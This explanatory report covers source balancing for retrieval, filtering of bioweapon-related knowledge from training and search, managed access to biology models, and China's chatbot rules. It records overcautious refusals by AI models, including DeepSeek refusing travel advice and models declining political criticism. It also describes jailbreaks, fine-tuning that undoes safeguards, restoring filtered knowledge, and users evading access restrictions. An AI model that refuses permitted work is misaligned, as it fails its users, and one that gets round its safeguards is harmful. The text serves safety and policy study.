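How well a quota balances documents depends on how accurate its labels are. Lai and colleagues and Tang and colleagues both took their labels from AllSides, an organisation that rates the political lean of American news sources. Lai and colleagues gave each article its outlet's rating. If a conservative magazine published an argument for a carbon tax, a quota based on outlets would count it on the wrong side. The ratings also describe American politics and may be no use to a library in another country.

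Labelling each document against the question, as Yang and colleagues do, avoids this problem but requires many more judgements. Ceron and colleagues had two people label 200 documents by whether they supported or opposed eight kinds of policy. Kappa measures how well two people agree, with 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Policy | Kappa |
| --- | --- |
| More environmental protection | 0.89 |
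| Stricter migration policy | 0.80 |
| Liberal economic policy | 0.70 |
| Law and order | 0.66 |
| More social welfare | 0.62 |
| Liberal society | 0.55 |
| Open foreign policy | 0.54 |
| Restrictive financial policy | 0.48 |

People can label documents about the environment or migration fairly reliably. On public finances or foreign policy, they would often disagree about which part of the quota a document counts toward. Combining the eight issues into a single left-right label makes this disagreement worse, because a document may support both open borders and low taxes.

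Deciding whether a single fact is slanted is even harder. Lai and colleagues asked five people to judge each of 594 facts, and their agreement, measured by kappa, was between 0.29 and 0.46, depending on the version used. Everyone considered "Rod Blagojevich undermined democracy" slanted, and nobody objected to a statement of Benjamin Netanyahu's age. But they split three to two over a sentence reporting that someone had described certain errors as "fundamental". A filter that automatically removed slanted facts would have to decide thousands of cases like that one out of its users' sight.

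An operator could have two people with different politics label each document, and fill the quota only with documents they both label the same way. Discarding the rest would do little harm on a topic with plenty of documents. Showing the labels beside the sources would also help, because users could report documents they think are on the wrong side.

### When the evidence favours one side

False balance means treating a settled finding as one opinion among several. In *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, Cheon (2026) tested three small open models and found that they mostly avoided false balance when a user expressed doubt about climate change, vaccine safety or evolution. Llama 3.1 8B asserted the scientific consensus on climate change more strongly to a sceptical user than to a neutral one, but its rebuttals of common vaccine myths were slightly weaker when the user was sceptical.

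These models had no retrieved documents, and adding them under a fixed quota could introduce the fault the models mostly avoided. Suppose a corpus has 100 documents on whether vaccines cause autism, 95 rejecting the claim and 5 supporting it. Five documents picked at random would all reject it 77% of the time. Under the quota, the model would always get two from each side, as long as the retriever ranked two from each side in its top 50. A user might reasonably conclude from the answer that scientists are evenly divided.

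Quotas protect a corpus against an attacker who floods it with documents on one side of a real dispute. But on a settled question, where the rejected side has hardly any documents, quotas guarantee two of the five places to whoever writes the first two documents for that side. Yang and colleagues didn't test this, because they chose questions with real arguments on both sides.

The best argument for balance is that somebody has to declare a question settled, and that person may be wrong or have an interest in ending the argument. A ministry that could exempt its own policies from the quota could easily keep critics out of its chatbot. Balance also suits questions that evidence alone can't answer. Economists may one day agree on how many jobs a higher minimum wage eliminates, but people could still disagree about whether the higher pay is worth the lost jobs.

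Many political questions involve disputes about both facts and values, so an operator could treat the parts separately. Documents on whether vaccines cause autism should reflect the strength of the evidence. The quota makes sense for documents on whether schools should require vaccination, because people who accept the same evidence can disagree about parents' rights. Cases in which the facts are uncertain remain hard, and the operator should record who classified each question and why.

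Ranking documents by strength of evidence is difficult to automate. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) propose one method in *Beyond Semantic Relevance*. They note that someone who asks how shark cartilage stops tumours tends to get documents that share the false assumption, because those match the question best. Their system adds false assumptions or distractions to training questions and tests whether a model can still answer correctly using a given document. If the model succeeds on three of four versions, the document scores 0.75. A smaller model learns to predict these scores, and the system declines to answer when no document scores high enough.

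Liu and colleagues report that retrievers trained this way outperformed standard ones on misleading questions. But the training requires questions with known correct answers, so it suits the shark cartilage question but doesn't help with the minimum wage.

Even where balance is appropriate, a quota of two documents per side is crude. A debate about health care may have four serious positions, and the quota would require sorting them into two sides or labeling some neutral. Each side's documents are also chosen by how well they match the question, so one side might be represented by its best economist and the other by an angry blog post. Lester Asheim's ideal librarian would look for the strongest book on each side. A curator could similarly choose a few good documents for each position in advance, at least for the disputes users ask about most.

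## Dangerous biology: removing it from training and from search

Whereas a curator tries to give the model more documents from the neglected side of a political dispute, some developers try to keep it from seeing any documents about biology that could help someone make a weapon. Two experiments published in August 2025 found that removing such documents from training reduces what a model knows about the subject. One of them also found that the model can use the missing information when someone supplies it.

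### Why ignorance is safer than refusal

A model trained to refuse dangerous questions still has the knowledge to answer them. Users can sometimes get an answer with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around safety training. If the model is open-weight (anyone can download it), they can also fine-tune it, or train it further on text they choose. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) reports that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undo existing safeguards. The developer can't recall downloaded copies.

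*Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI's shorter account of the study it led, gives the example of a model that doesn't know how to make a bomb. Such a model is unlikely to be much help to a bomber, even if it never refuses.

This reasoning applies to facts more than to behaviour. In other studies, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to manipulate into harmful replies. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that precise scientific facts come from a few documents, whereas a model needs no particular fact to be abusive or comply with a bad request. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly finds that filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

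### Screening 410 million documents

O'Brien and colleagues trained several versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They screened the training documents in up to two stages:

1. A language model compiled a list of 6,178 technical terms from papers on subjects related to biological weapons. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of the terms.
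2. A small classifier, trained partly on papers that experts had labelled, scored the flagged documents and removed those above a threshold.

The "strong" filter skipped the second stage and removed every document the program flagged, which was 8.42% of the documents (about 35 million) in the main phase of training and 9.36% in a short final phase. The "weak" filter was still very broad, because it did the same in the main phase and used the classifier only in the final phase, where it removed 4.96%. Even the most elaborate version of the screening added less than 1% to the computing that training required.

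The researchers measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test. Its questions are harmless in themselves but cover knowledge related to biological weapons. Many are easy to guess, and always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, so the researchers dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also ran a version without showing the model the options and checked which of the four answers it rated most likely. Random guessing would score 25% on either version.

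| Test | No filter | Strong filter | Weak filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous biology, options shown | 43.0% | 35.4% | 34.0% |
| Dangerous biology, options hidden | 36.3% | 24.4% | 26.8% |
| MMLU, an exam on 57 subjects | 44.9% | 43.2% | 44.8% |
| Average of four general tests, including MMLU | 56.1% | 55.5% | 57.9% |

With the answer options hidden, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. With the options shown, they kept at least half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing. They may have used test-taking tricks that the researchers hadn't ruled out, or they may have learned something from papers that got past the filter. Filtering hardly changed the models' general ability.

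The researchers also tried training on false biology that a Claude model had written for the purpose. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' scores on the test of dangerous biology.

### Putting the knowledge back

To test whether an attacker could restore the missing knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models on 24,453 papers about the removed subjects. They went through the papers twice, adjusting each model 10,000 times over about 300 million tokens. The filtered models' scores rose but stayed below the unfiltered model's.

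The comparison method, circuit breaking, did much worse. It trains a finished model so that its internal processing breaks down when the dangerous subject comes up. A little fine-tuning on the papers removed the protection, and so did fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning the filtered models on Wikipedia articles had no effect on their dangerous knowledge.

Casper went further in the University of Oxford's 2025 announcement of the study, saying that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". That is too strong, because the scores did rise. The paper is more careful and describes 10,000 steps as not very much. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and someone able to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands more.

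The researchers think collecting the papers would be the harder part for an attacker. WMDP's datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. That figure probably overstates the obstacle, since an attacker wouldn't need the tests, and the papers came from PubMed, a public index of medical research. But dangerous material should be harder to find than the harmless papers used as substitutes.

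Developers may be able to make it harder for an attacker to restore removed knowledge by retraining. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, used medical text as a harmless stand-in for dangerous biology. They removed it from training and also repeatedly trained the model to get worse at predicting it. For a model with 1 billion parameters, an attacker then needed more than 20 times as much medical text to match an unfiltered model as they needed after filtering alone.

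### When someone supplies the missing text

For retrieval systems, the most important result in *Deep Ignorance* comes from an open-book exam. A Claude model was given the abstracts of 1,000 papers on the removed subjects and told to write 1,000 multiple-choice questions that a non-expert would find hard alone but trivial with the abstract. The filtered models scored close to chance without the abstracts, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the right abstract was in the prompt. EleutherAI compares this to RAG with perfect retrieval.

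Removing papers from training therefore achieves little if the retriever can return the same papers. Removing them only from the retrieval corpus also achieves little if the model learned the material in training, since the Wikipedia experiments showed that a model can fill gaps in safe documents from its built-in knowledge. A developer who wants the model to be unable to answer has to remove the material from both places.

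An operator with a fixed corpus could screen it in much the same way as the training data. It could also check each page more closely, because a corpus of 100,000 pages is tiny compared with 410 million documents. If the assistant searches the open web, the operator can only filter the results. The developer of an open-weight model has even less control, because whoever downloads the model can attach any documents they like.

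Circuit breaking helped filtered models resist answering even when the abstract was in the prompt. But none of the defences worked when the researchers first fine-tuned the models and then supplied the abstracts.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker with a search tool could read the documents directly, so the model would add little. That is fair for this exam, in which each answer was in a single abstract. The argument is weaker for a model that can find dozens of papers, combine them and explain them to a beginner. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says Claude Fable 5 can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and a model like that offers much more than a search engine does.

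### Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic tested filtering on a wider range of material, covering chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of recognising harmful documents and scored most of them with F1, which combines precision and recall by the same formula as in the test of GOV.UK questions. Here, precision is the share of flagged documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that are flagged. A perfect classifier scores 1. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, working from written rules, scored 0.96 but was too expensive to run on all the training data. The researchers instead used a much smaller model they had trained for the task, which scored 0.94.

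At the threshold Anthropic chose, filtering cut the trained model's accuracy on dangerous questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing would score 25%, so the model's lead over guessing fell from 8.7 points to 5.8, the 33% reduction that Anthropic reports. Accuracy did not drop significantly on tests of general knowledge, prose, code, or chemistry and biology. The mathematics results were noisier.

This is a modest effect for such accurate classifiers. One likely reason is that the researchers tested the classifiers on artificial documents, which Claude models had written in answer to dangerous and harmless exam questions. Real training data is much messier. When the researchers added Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the classifier with the best score, as a second check, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained with no filter.

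The list of terms in *Deep Ignorance* had a much lower F1, between 0.61 and 0.73 depending on the test documents, yet models trained on data filtered with it lost most of the targeted knowledge. The two experiments used different models and subjects, so their results aren't directly comparable. But the list caught 98% of the relevant documents, and F1 weights this recall no more heavily than precision. A developer who worries more about a weapon than about losing some good papers should give recall more weight.

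Chen and colleagues left it to future work to test whether fine-tuning or text in the prompt would restore what the filter had removed. Given the open-book result, text in the prompt very likely would.

### The ordinary biology that goes too

*Deep Ignorance* includes a small random sample of the documents that the weak filter removed from the final phase of training, after the classifier had checked them. Among them were:

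- a review of whether infections cause Crohn's disease
- a study of patients with hepatitis B
- an article on why patients reject lung transplants
- Wikipedia's article on combining antibiotics
- a news story about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic
- Wikipedia's article on a 2020 college basketball tournament that the pandemic cut short.

The first-stage list was even cruder, with terms such as "bioinformatics" and "inactivated vaccine". Its precision and recall on the researchers' test documents imply that it flagged about half of the harmless ones, which were mostly about general biology. Dangerous papers are much rarer in the training data, so an even larger share of what it removed there must have been harmless. The researchers acknowledge that their filters probably have high false-positive rates, but they didn't measure these rates on the training data.

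The study found a minor effect on school and college biology, but it left virology and medical genetics out of that test because they were too close to the removed material. It therefore doesn't measure the loss to virologists or vaccine researchers, who would probably lose the most. The study even counts part of the loss as a success, because the questions on its test of dangerous biology are about harmless knowledge. One example concerns using viruses to deliver genes, which is everyday work in gene therapy.

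*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) comes closest to measuring how removing one subject affects neighbouring ones. Rathi and Radford tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology, and compared deleting whole documents with deleting only the medical tokens inside them. When both methods reduced medical knowledge by the same amount, deleting tokens preserved more biology. Their largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on biology questions.

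Filtering also became more effective as the models grew. With token filtering, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute, compared with about 1/30 for document filtering. This suggests that a developer could preserve more ordinary biology without weakening the filter. But exam scores don't show how useful such a model would be to a researcher.

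Some developers of specialised biology models have removed far more, including the kind of data that vaccine designers work with. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the training data for Evo 2 excludes the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms, and the data for ESM3-open excludes a large set of viral proteins.

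### Letting the filtered model filter again

If removing harmful documents once makes a model safer, a developer could use that model to screen the documents again. Robin Young's *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* proposes repeating this process:

1. Train a model on the current documents.
2. Have the model score every document against written rules and remove those above a threshold.
3. Train a new model on what is left, and start again.

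If each round removes a fraction p of the remaining harmful documents, the share left after n rounds is (1 − p)ⁿ. At 50% a round, about 3% would be left after five rounds. Because the process only removes documents, it must eventually reach a point where a model trained on the remaining documents flags none of them for removal, and it stops there.

Young presents this end point as an advantage, but it is also the main danger. Suppose the first model wrongly removes most papers on virus evolution. The second model then learns little about the subject, so it may misclassify the few remaining papers and remove them too. The final model approves a collection with no papers on virus evolution, and the process has no step for restoring documents. Errors accumulate by the same formula as improvements. If each round wrongly removes 2% of the remaining legitimate biology, 10% is gone after five rounds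 and 18% after ten.

Young worries about the opposite mistake, that a model with little experience of harmful text may fail to recognise it. The proposal's answer is that such text would stand out as unusual, but so would text from a rare, harmless speciality. It is somewhat reassuring that Rathi and Radford's token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than unfiltered ones did. A model can evidently recognise a subject it knows little about, though telling a dangerous paper from a useful one within that subject is harder.

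The proposal also gives an upper limit on how much useful material filtering would remove. If 1% of useful documents are also harmful, removing 90% of harmful documents should lose at most 0.9% of the useful ones. That holds only if the filter never removes a harmless document and doesn't remove useful harmful documents at a higher rate than other harmful ones. Real filters do remove harmless documents, as the basketball article shows.

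Young suggests that people audit a sample of the final collection, as libraries do with theirs. This would find harmful documents the filter missed, but reviewers can't find missing papers by reading the ones that remain, so they would also need a sample of the rejected documents from every round, specialists to judge them, and the power to restore them. A second model trained on unfiltered data could be used to find disagreements with the filtered model, since it wouldn't have the same gaps. Another option in the paper is to include dangerous but useful documents less often in training instead of deleting them.

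All of this is theoretical, because Young could not train the models and called on others to run the experiment. Developers may already do something similar between generations, since Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter the training data for Llama 3.

### Removal for everyone or access for some

Removing virology from a model's training data takes that knowledge away from virologists as well as attackers. In 2026, the leading American AI companies instead tried to keep the knowledge in their models and limit who could use it.

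Anthropic loosened Fable 5's biology filter in August but kept passing requests it still blocked to a weaker model, Opus 5. It acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 wasn't yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and promised a route for vetted researchers. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that a safety margin also still blocked some low-risk questions.

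OpenAI built a separate model for life sciences research, GPT-Rosalind, and announced it in April 2026 in *Introducing GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. Eligible organisations around the world have been able to apply since September 11. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, an organisation at launch had to do legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against abuse, and restrict the model to approved users in a secure environment.

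A university or drug company can meet such conditions, but an independent researcher, a student or a small laboratory in a poor country may not be able to, even if their purpose is honest. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, which offers less restricted services, is only for select institutions that already have service agreements with the company. OpenAI acknowledges on the same page that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work. However, it sponsors access for some vetted developers of tools against pandemics, as Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Rosalind Biodefense, offers federal agencies early access*.

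Vetting also has to work when people lie. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes users who got around Anthropic's geographic restrictions and disguised the purpose of their work. The company cut them off without knowing whether they meant harm. That was probably the right decision, but an honest researcher in the same position would need a way to appeal.

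In these programmes, the company that sells the model also decides who is trustworthy. Outside proposals could lead to common standards. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) is one such proposal, for specialised biology tools. It comes from NTI, a security organisation that wants to limit the most powerful biological models to responsible researchers.

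O'Brien and colleagues suggest combining removal with vetting. A company would train the model without the dangerous material, put that material in a separate database, and let the model search it only when working for a trusted user. The open-book result is a weakness in a model that anyone can download, but it becomes useful when the company controls the search.

| Approach | What a vetted virologist gets | What someone who jailbreaks the public model gets |
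| --- | --- | --- |
| Remove the material for everyone | A model without it | A model without it |
| Keep it in the model and limit access | A model with it | Possibly the dangerous knowledge |
| Remove it from the model and open a database to vetted users | A model without it, plus the documents | A model without it |

The database looks like the best of these options for a company that runs its own model. The company could add a wrongly excluded paper in a minute, log every search, and give each project only the part of the database it needs, so a hepatitis laboratory wouldn't have to get everything on every virus. It could also let outside specialists decide what goes in the database and who may search it, which is much harder to arrange for knowledge spread through a model.

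A filtered model that looks up the material may be less useful to researchers than a model trained on it. Even when given the right abstract, the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* didn't quite match the unfiltered one, and answering a question from one abstract is far easier than planning an experiment. A company should have virologists try such a system on their own work before removing the material from its model's training data.

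## China's rules for what chatbots may learn and say

OpenAI and Anthropic decide for themselves how much biology to withhold from ordinary users. In China, the government tells AI companies what their chatbots must not learn or say, including pornography, terrorist propaganda and some political opinions.

The basic rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, which took effect on August 15, 2023. Chatbots must uphold "core socialist values" and must not incite subversion or harm the nation's image, as Pan and Xu (2026) explain in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*. Before launching a service that could sway public opinion, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Companies had registered 611 services by November 2025,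 according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*.

Two documents set out what the assessment involves. The first, TC260-003, is TC260's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). TC260 is a national committee on cybersecurity standards. The second is a national standard with almost the same title, Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), which succeeded the first on November 1, 2025 and keeps most of its numbers. Baidu, Alibaba, several universities and a research institute of the police ministry helped draft both, and DeepSeek helped draft the second.

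### How a company chooses its training data

A company screens its training data in four steps:

1. Before collecting from a source, it checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", it can't collect anything from that source.
2. After collecting, it checks each source again, with the same limit.
3. It filters everything it has kept, using methods such as keywords, classifiers and spot checks by people.
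4. People check at least 4,000 random items from the result, and at least 96% must be free of every risk on an official list. Software checks at least 10% of the data, with a pass mark of 98%.

The 2025 standard counts a whole domain name as one source. Suppose a news site has 10,000 articles, 600 of which contain something on the list. That is 6%, so the company can't use any of the site, including the 9,400 acceptable articles. If only 400 articles contained such material, the company would just have to filter those out. A company could therefore lose a newspaper's sports and weather pages because the paper regularly covers protests. None of the four steps measures how much acceptable material a company throws away.

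TC260 also barred companies from training on information that China's cybersecurity rules block. The 2025 standard's section on data sources has no such clause, but it still requires a "reasonable" combination of domestic and foreign sources.

These steps apply only to training data, not to the documents a chatbot searches when it answers. Its answers must still meet the rules on output.

### Thirty-one risks

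The official list contains 31 safety risks in five groups, and companies must prepare most thoroughly for the first:

| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum banned keywords per risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Violating core socialist values | 8 | Inciting subversion, harming the national image, promoting terrorism, pornography | 200 |
| Discrimination | 9 | By ethnicity, belief, gender or health | 100 |
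| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing copyright, disclosing trade secrets | None |
| Violating other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy | None |
| Failing the needs of sensitive services | 2 | Grossly inaccurate or useless content in medical or financial services | None |

Regulators in most countries would recognise the last four groups. The first puts criticism of the state together with terrorism and pornography, so any total is hard to interpret. *China is worried AI threatens party rule* (Woo, 2025) reports that the authorities removed 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful AI-generated content in three months. That figure alone doesn't show how many were political and how many were pornography or fraud.

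The wording is also very broad. Unlike spreading "false and harmful information", which is one of the risks in the first group, harming the national image doesn't require the information to be false, so an accurate account of a famine or a mining disaster could qualify.

The list doesn't name biological or chemical weapons. TC260 includes a general paragraph telling companies to watch for them, but it sets no minimum number of test questions about them, so a company could meet every stated minimum without asking its model how to make one.

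### Questions to refuse and questions to answer

Each company has to compile two sets of at least 500 questions. One contains questions the model should refuse, with at least 20 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups. The other contains questions it should answer, on subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, as well as gender, age, occupation and health. The company then tries at least 300 from each set:

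| Question set | Pass mark | Result needed on 300 questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Should refuse | At least 95% refused | 285 or more refusals |
| Should answer | At most 5% refused | 15 or fewer refusals |

The pass marks limit underblocking and overblocking separately. A model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the questions it should refuse but fail completely on those it should answer. The 2025 standard moved these figures to an appendix of reference methods, but its main text still tells companies to refuse extreme questions and answer all others.

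The limit on refusals is a good idea that other operators could copy. A company that fears a regulator has good reason to refuse too much, just as web filter vendors had reason to block too much. If Ex Libris had tested its library research assistant with 300 ordinary history questions and allowed only 15 refusals, it might have found the blocked Tulsa searches before librarians did.

But the 5% limit applies only to questions that a company places in the set to be answered. If a question about the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in June 1989 is in the other set, refusing it counts as a success. The limit then measures how closely the model follows the official classification, and does not help a user who disagrees with it.

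A separate test requires at least 90% of a model's output to be free of all 31 risks, including harm to the national image. The model should answer questions about China's political system, but a critical answer may count against it. The safest way for a company to pass both tests is to have the model give the government's view. Even under the accuracy rule, answers should fit "common scientific knowledge and mainstream perception".

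Reports from 2024 suggest that in practice the assessment demanded more than the published minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC*, a blog post quoting the Wall Street Journal, reports that companies had to submit 5,000 to 10,000 questions that their model would decline, roughly half of them political. According to Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*, an employee quoted by the Financial Times said that officials audited the company's model and failed it without a clear reason. The company asked its competitors what to change and passed months later. Companies that don't know why they failed have a reason to make their models refuse more than the rules require.

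The limit may also matter less after launch. Eulerpool's *China Tightens AI Supervision with Stricter Censorship Regulations* (2024), which summarises the same Financial Times reporting, cites a developer who said that nobody checked refusals once a model was live, and that some models blocked every question about Xi Jinping. This is one anonymous account, but a cautious company would be tempted to block such questions.

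Under the 2024 document, a company should take measures such as suspending service to a user who enters three banned inputs in a row or five in a day. Under the 2025 standard, companies can set these limits themselves. A Chinese user who kept rewording a blocked question, as Ex Libris advised librarians to do, might therefore lose access.

### 145 questions for nine models

The best peer-reviewed comparison of refusals is Pan and Xu's. They compiled 145 questions on Chinese politics from Human Rights Watch reports, Wikipedia pages that China had blocked, and events censored on social media. They asked each question in up to 100 separate conversations with four Chinese and five American models, dating from 2023 and 2025.

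When Pan and Xu asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60% of the time, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The American models refused between 0% and 2.8% of the time. Pan and Xu detected refusals by looking for short replies with phrases such as "sorry" or "I cannot". This method agreed with human judgement more than 90% of the time.

These rates don't show that the Chinese models broke the 5% limit, because many of the questions would belong in the set that models are supposed to refuse. They also don't show how often ordinary users get a refusal, since the researchers chose subjects that the government was known to censor. However, models can refuse innocent questions too. When Pan and Xu asked DeepSeek for travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, it refused, possibly because rocks nearby bear an inscription praising Mao Zedong.

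The results on accuracy are less clear. DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate about 22% of the time, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM were within the American range at about 8%. Some wrong answers left out the main point. One described internet controls without mentioning the system for blocking foreign websites. Another wrong answer called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize laureate, a Japanese scientist who worked on nuclear weapons. That could be deliberate concealment, but models also make up biographies of people who rarely appear in their training data.

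### Training data, later training or filters

A Chinese model may refuse because its training data lacks the answer, because its developer later trained it to refuse, or because a separate filter blocks the question. To gauge how much the training data could explain, Pan and Xu asked the same questions in English. Every model tested in both languages refused more often in Chinese, but this gap was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models. Chinese-language training data is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation.

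Pan and Xu also looked at 30 less sensitive questions, on subjects that China allows people to discuss. The gap between Chinese and American models was much smaller on these, so weaker technology can't explain the refusals either. ChatGLM, the only Chinese model released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. That fits with regulation causing the refusals, but ChatGLM's university origins may also have mattered, and Pan and Xu don't claim to have proved a cause.

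In *State media control influences large language models* (*Nature*, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues found that 1.64% of the Chinese documents in CulturaX, a public training dataset, shared long passages with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. These matching documents were about 41 times as numerous as those from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matching documents were on known government or news sites, so excluding official domains wouldn't remove most of this material.

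The researchers then further trained Llama 2, an American model with little Chinese in its training data, on different sets of Chinese texts. After training on 6,400 state-scripted articles, its answers were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random Chinese web pages. So slanted documents can change a model's answers through training as well as through retrieval.

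The two studies suggest that refusal and slant have partly different causes. GPT-4o refused none of Pan and Xu's questions. But when Waight and colleagues asked it political questions in both languages, raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China's leaders and institutions 84% of the time (Osmonbekov, 2026, *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*). If language made no difference, the figure would be about 50%. OpenAI doesn't have to follow the Chinese rules, so training data is the most likely source of the slant, but that data didn't make the model refuse.

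There is also some evidence for the other two causes. Ernie Bot sometimes tells users to change the subject and erases the conversation, which seems to come from software outside the model. DeepSeek's model can be downloaded and run without the company's filters, and some developers have altered it so that it no longer refuses. Colville, Yang and colleagues report in *Guided Intelligence* that such versions still gave answers shaped by official policy, so the slant must be in the model itself. Nobody outside the companies can say how much of DeepSeek's 36% comes from each cause.

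### A chatbot with Xi Jinping's doctrine

In May 2024, a research institute under the internet regulator announced a model that drew on seven databases, including one on Xi Jinping Thought, the president's political doctrine. The other six were mostly about information technology, according to The Independent's *China's latest AI chatbot is trained on President Xi Jinping's political ideology*. The institute launched the model for internal use, and users could choose which database to query.

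Western journalists nicknamed the model "Chat Xi PT", but Table.Media (2024) describes it as an aid for administrators, with Xi Jinping Thought in a secondary role. Zhuang's *China rolls out large language model AI based on Xi Jinping Thought* gives the doctrine a larger role. The list of databases fits Table.Media's description better.

The regulator's magazine claimed that the documents' authority guaranteed the quality of the answers. Authoritative documents can guarantee at most that the model reports the official position correctly. The same is true of GOV.UK Chat, but British users can also ask a chatbot that the government doesn't run.

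### The government's reasons and its critics

The introduction to the 2025 standard says that generative AI has created many new cybersecurity risks and urgently needs a safety baseline. The standard is aimed mainly at services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Xi has spoken of "unprecedented risks", and Woo reports that officials also worry about regulating too much and falling behind the United States. Some of the rules would be welcome anywhere, such as those that require companies to get people's consent before training on their personal information and to let parents limit how long children use a chatbot.

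The political rules are harder to justify as safety measures. The Chinese standard doesn't require evidence that an accurate answer about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown would injure anyone. The government also decides what counts as harm when the information is about its own conduct.

*The Party's AI* (2025), from the Australian security think tank ASPI, argues that China is using AI to automate censorship and suppress dissent before it spreads. Colville and colleagues, whose work was funded by a Swedish defence agency, think that critics focus too much on chatbots' refusals to answer. They tested models from ten companies, including some that other developers had built on Chinese models, and found none completely free of official guidance. Their study was qualitative, so it can't show how often models give answers shaped by that guidance.

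ChinaTalk's *Censorship’s Impact on China’s Chatbots* assesses the results more favourably, finding that leading Chinese models still answered open-ended questions well when the subject didn't trigger censorship. CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) points out that it is unclear how far companies follow the standards while they rush to release new models.

Pan and Xu expect people who know little about politics to lose the most. Someone who already knows about Liu Xiaobo may ask a chatbot about him only to test it, but someone who has just come across his name needs the answer. Readers in Llano County could still buy a book their library had removed, but people in China have fewer alternatives because their government also blocks Western chatbots and many foreign websites.

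Chatbots also refuse some requests in places where Chinese law doesn't apply. Osmonbekov describes a test in which researchers for Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body, worked from Australia and asked ten models from six companies, five of them American, to write political criticism. On average, the models refused 34% of requests about countries with restrictive speech laws, including China, and 14% of those about freer countries. Claude Sonnet 4 refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi and fulfilled all five about Donald Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused no requests for political material about any country, so a company can evidently avoid such refusals.
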